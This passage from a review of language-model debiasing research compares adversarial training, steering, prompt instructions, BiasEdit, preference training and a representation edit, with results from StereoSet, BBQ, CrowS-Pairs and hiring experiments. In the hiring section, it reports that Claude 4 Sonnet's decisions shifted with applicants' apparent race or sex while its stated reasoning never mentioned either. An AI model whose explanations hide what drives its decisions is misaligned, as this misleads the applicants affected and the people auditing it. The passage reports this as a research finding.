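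Jin and colleagues had more success with debiasing at an intermediate stage. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with an adversary, then on another task without one. In one test, they trained the adversary to detect African American English while the model learned to recognise abusive tweets. They then fine-tuned the model on a second collection of tweets and tested it on a large set of tweets in African American English, all of which they treated as harmless. The model wrongly flagged 18.8% of them, compared with 21.0% when the first stage had no adversary and 22.5% when they used the adversary only on the second collection.

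The apparent success for transfer is modest, and more varied training data worked about as well as the adversary. When Jin and colleagues added hate speech data to the first stage in other runs, models with no debiasing flagged only about 19%.

In a second test, a model learned to predict occupations from biographies while an adversary hid gender. The model then learned a task further from the original, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its performance differed by 9.3 points between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them, compared with 10.5 points when the first stage had no adversary. The difference was 8.0 points for a model that skipped the first stage, so debiasing offset only part of the increase caused by training on biographies.

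Ernst and colleagues also tested whether the effect of debiasing carried over when they fine-tuned their BERT model to predict occupations. The debiased model was fairer than the control, but they had to freeze more than ten of its 13 layers to preserve the effect, and freezing them made it less accurate. Resampling the training data gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy. Freezing layers doesn't always preserve fairness. When Jin and colleagues froze the whole debiased encoder in their tweet experiment, the share of African American English tweets that the model wrongly flagged rose from 19% to 35%.

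### How an adversary for dialect affected another bias

Jin and colleagues also trained models to reduce two or three biases at once, which gives some direct evidence on whether an adversary for one bias interferes with reducing another. To reduce bias against mentions of groups, such as "Muslim", they penalized the models for relying on those words. For dialect bias, they used either a similar penalty or an adversary. They then trained the models to detect hate speech on a different site, Gab or Stormfront, without further debiasing. The table shows how unevenly the models raised false alarms about sentences mentioning different groups, so lower is better.

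| First-stage data, then final data | No debiasing | Penalty for dialect | Adversary for dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront and tweets, then Gab | 12.4 | 12.3 | 21.3 |
| Gab and tweets, then Stormfront | 11.0 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Gab, tweets and biographies, then Stormfront | 12.2 | 10.0 | 13.2 |

In the first row, the model with an adversary for dialect treated mentions of groups much less evenly than a model with no debiasing. Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalty was consistently better for other biases, but results varied by about one to four points between runs, so only the first row shows a clear difference. The table gives reason to check whether an adversary has side effects, but not to expect them every time.

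### Side effects of four other methods

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran a much larger study of side effects, but none of their four techniques was adversarial. They used ten open models with one to seven billion parameters, from seven families including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In each of 160 runs, they applied one technique to one of StereoSet's four dimensions (gender, profession, race and religion) and then measured all four, which gave 640 measurements.

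| Technique | What it does | Runs that reduced stereotyping on the treated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Subtracts a "bias direction" from one layer's representation | 35% |
| Activation patching | Does the same in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | Adds an instruction to avoid the bias | 45% |
| BiasEdit | Changes some of the model's weights so that it prefers stereotypes and anti-stereotypes equally | 72.5% |

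BiasEdit's success rate may be flattering, because it learned its changes from StereoSet items, apparently the same ones that the researchers used for testing.

The main results use a score called ICAT, which combines stereotyping with coherence. Coherence, $C$, is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one, and $S$ is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype:

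$$\text{ICAT} = C \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100 - S)}{50}.$$

ICAT scores improved significantly on the treated dimension in 20.6% of runs and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements on untreated dimensions. These figures measure improvement and harm respectively, so comparing them doesn't show that side effects were more common than intended effects.

ICAT can fall even when a model stereotypes less, because the score also depends on coherence. For example, a model with a coherence of 90 that prefers the stereotype 60% of the time has an ICAT of 72. If a treatment lowers these figures to 75 and 55%, ICAT falls to 67.5. Lost coherence probably explains some of the declines in ICAT, because average coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and generally fell more in smaller ones. Treating profession lowered ICAT for profession by an average of 3.2 points. Treating race lowered it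 by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for profession.

Chand and colleagues also found many runs in which stereotyping fell on the treated dimension but rose on another. They think this happens because models don't store race, gender and religion as separate concepts, so changing one affects the others. Among untreated dimensions, religion had both the largest improvements and the largest harms, but it had only 78 test items, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points. StereoSet also contains many poor items, which makes small shifts hard to interpret.

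### When treating one bias helps or harms another

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found side effects with a different method and benchmark. They used preference training rather than adversarial debiasing, teaching three models of seven or eight billion parameters to prefer the correct answer in pairs of answers to BBQ's gender questions. Overall accuracy then improved for most of the nine attributes they tested. But on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", all three models got significantly worse on physical appearance. Paraschou and colleagues also report declines for sexual orientation and disability.

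An overall score can hide a loss on one type of question behind a gain on another. BBQ has 788 ambiguous and 788 clear questions about physical appearance. If a model gained 100 correct answers on the clear questions and lost 60 on the ambiguous ones, its overall accuracy would rise, but it would more often attribute something bad or good to people without evidence.

Treating some biases has also improved scores for others. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, trained models to make the same word predictions whichever group a sentence mentioned. They treated only gender and race, again without an adversary, but CrowS-Pairs scores also improved for religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. They suggest that different biases are related inside a model, so reducing one can reduce others. Chand and colleagues use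 much the same idea to explain harmful side effects. Related biases make side effects likely, but these can be good or bad, so a developer has to measure each untreated attribute. The average can mislead here too. One small model's overall CrowS-Pairs score went from 58.2 to 46.2, past the neutral mark of 50, which means it now favored anti-stereotypical sentences more often than stereotypical ones.

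### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Debiasing can also fail when the attribute and the task stay the same but the prompt changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and in simple prompts these instructions left almost no gap in interview rates.

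The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and white applicants grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in one Mistral model. The gap was between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants. The gap remained when the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

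Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

Their alternative was to edit the model's representations while it read the prompt. For race and for gender, they calculated the average representation of each of two groups and took the direction $u$ from one average to the other (after some rescaling). They then changed every representation $v$, at every layer, to

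$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $v \cdot u$ is the position of $v$ along that direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If the averages for Black and white applicants were at positions 2 and 4, for example, the edit would move everyone to 3. This is a linear method related to LEACE, and it involves no adversary.

In four open models, the edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1, with the instructions still in the prompt. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This is good evidence that the edit transfers to new wording, because Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short artificial scenarios, not résumés. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Employers that use a commercial model through its provider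 usually can't make such an edit, because they can't access the model's representations.

Hiring tools may also summarize and rank résumés, which interview rates don't measure. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that résumé summaries written by language models differed meaningfully by the applicant's apparent race more often than by gender. It also found that models ranking applicants could react as much to changes unrelated to demographics as to demographic ones, so some apparent bias may be general instability. Karvonen and Marks didn't test summaries or rankings, and their debiasing and measurements covered only race and gender.
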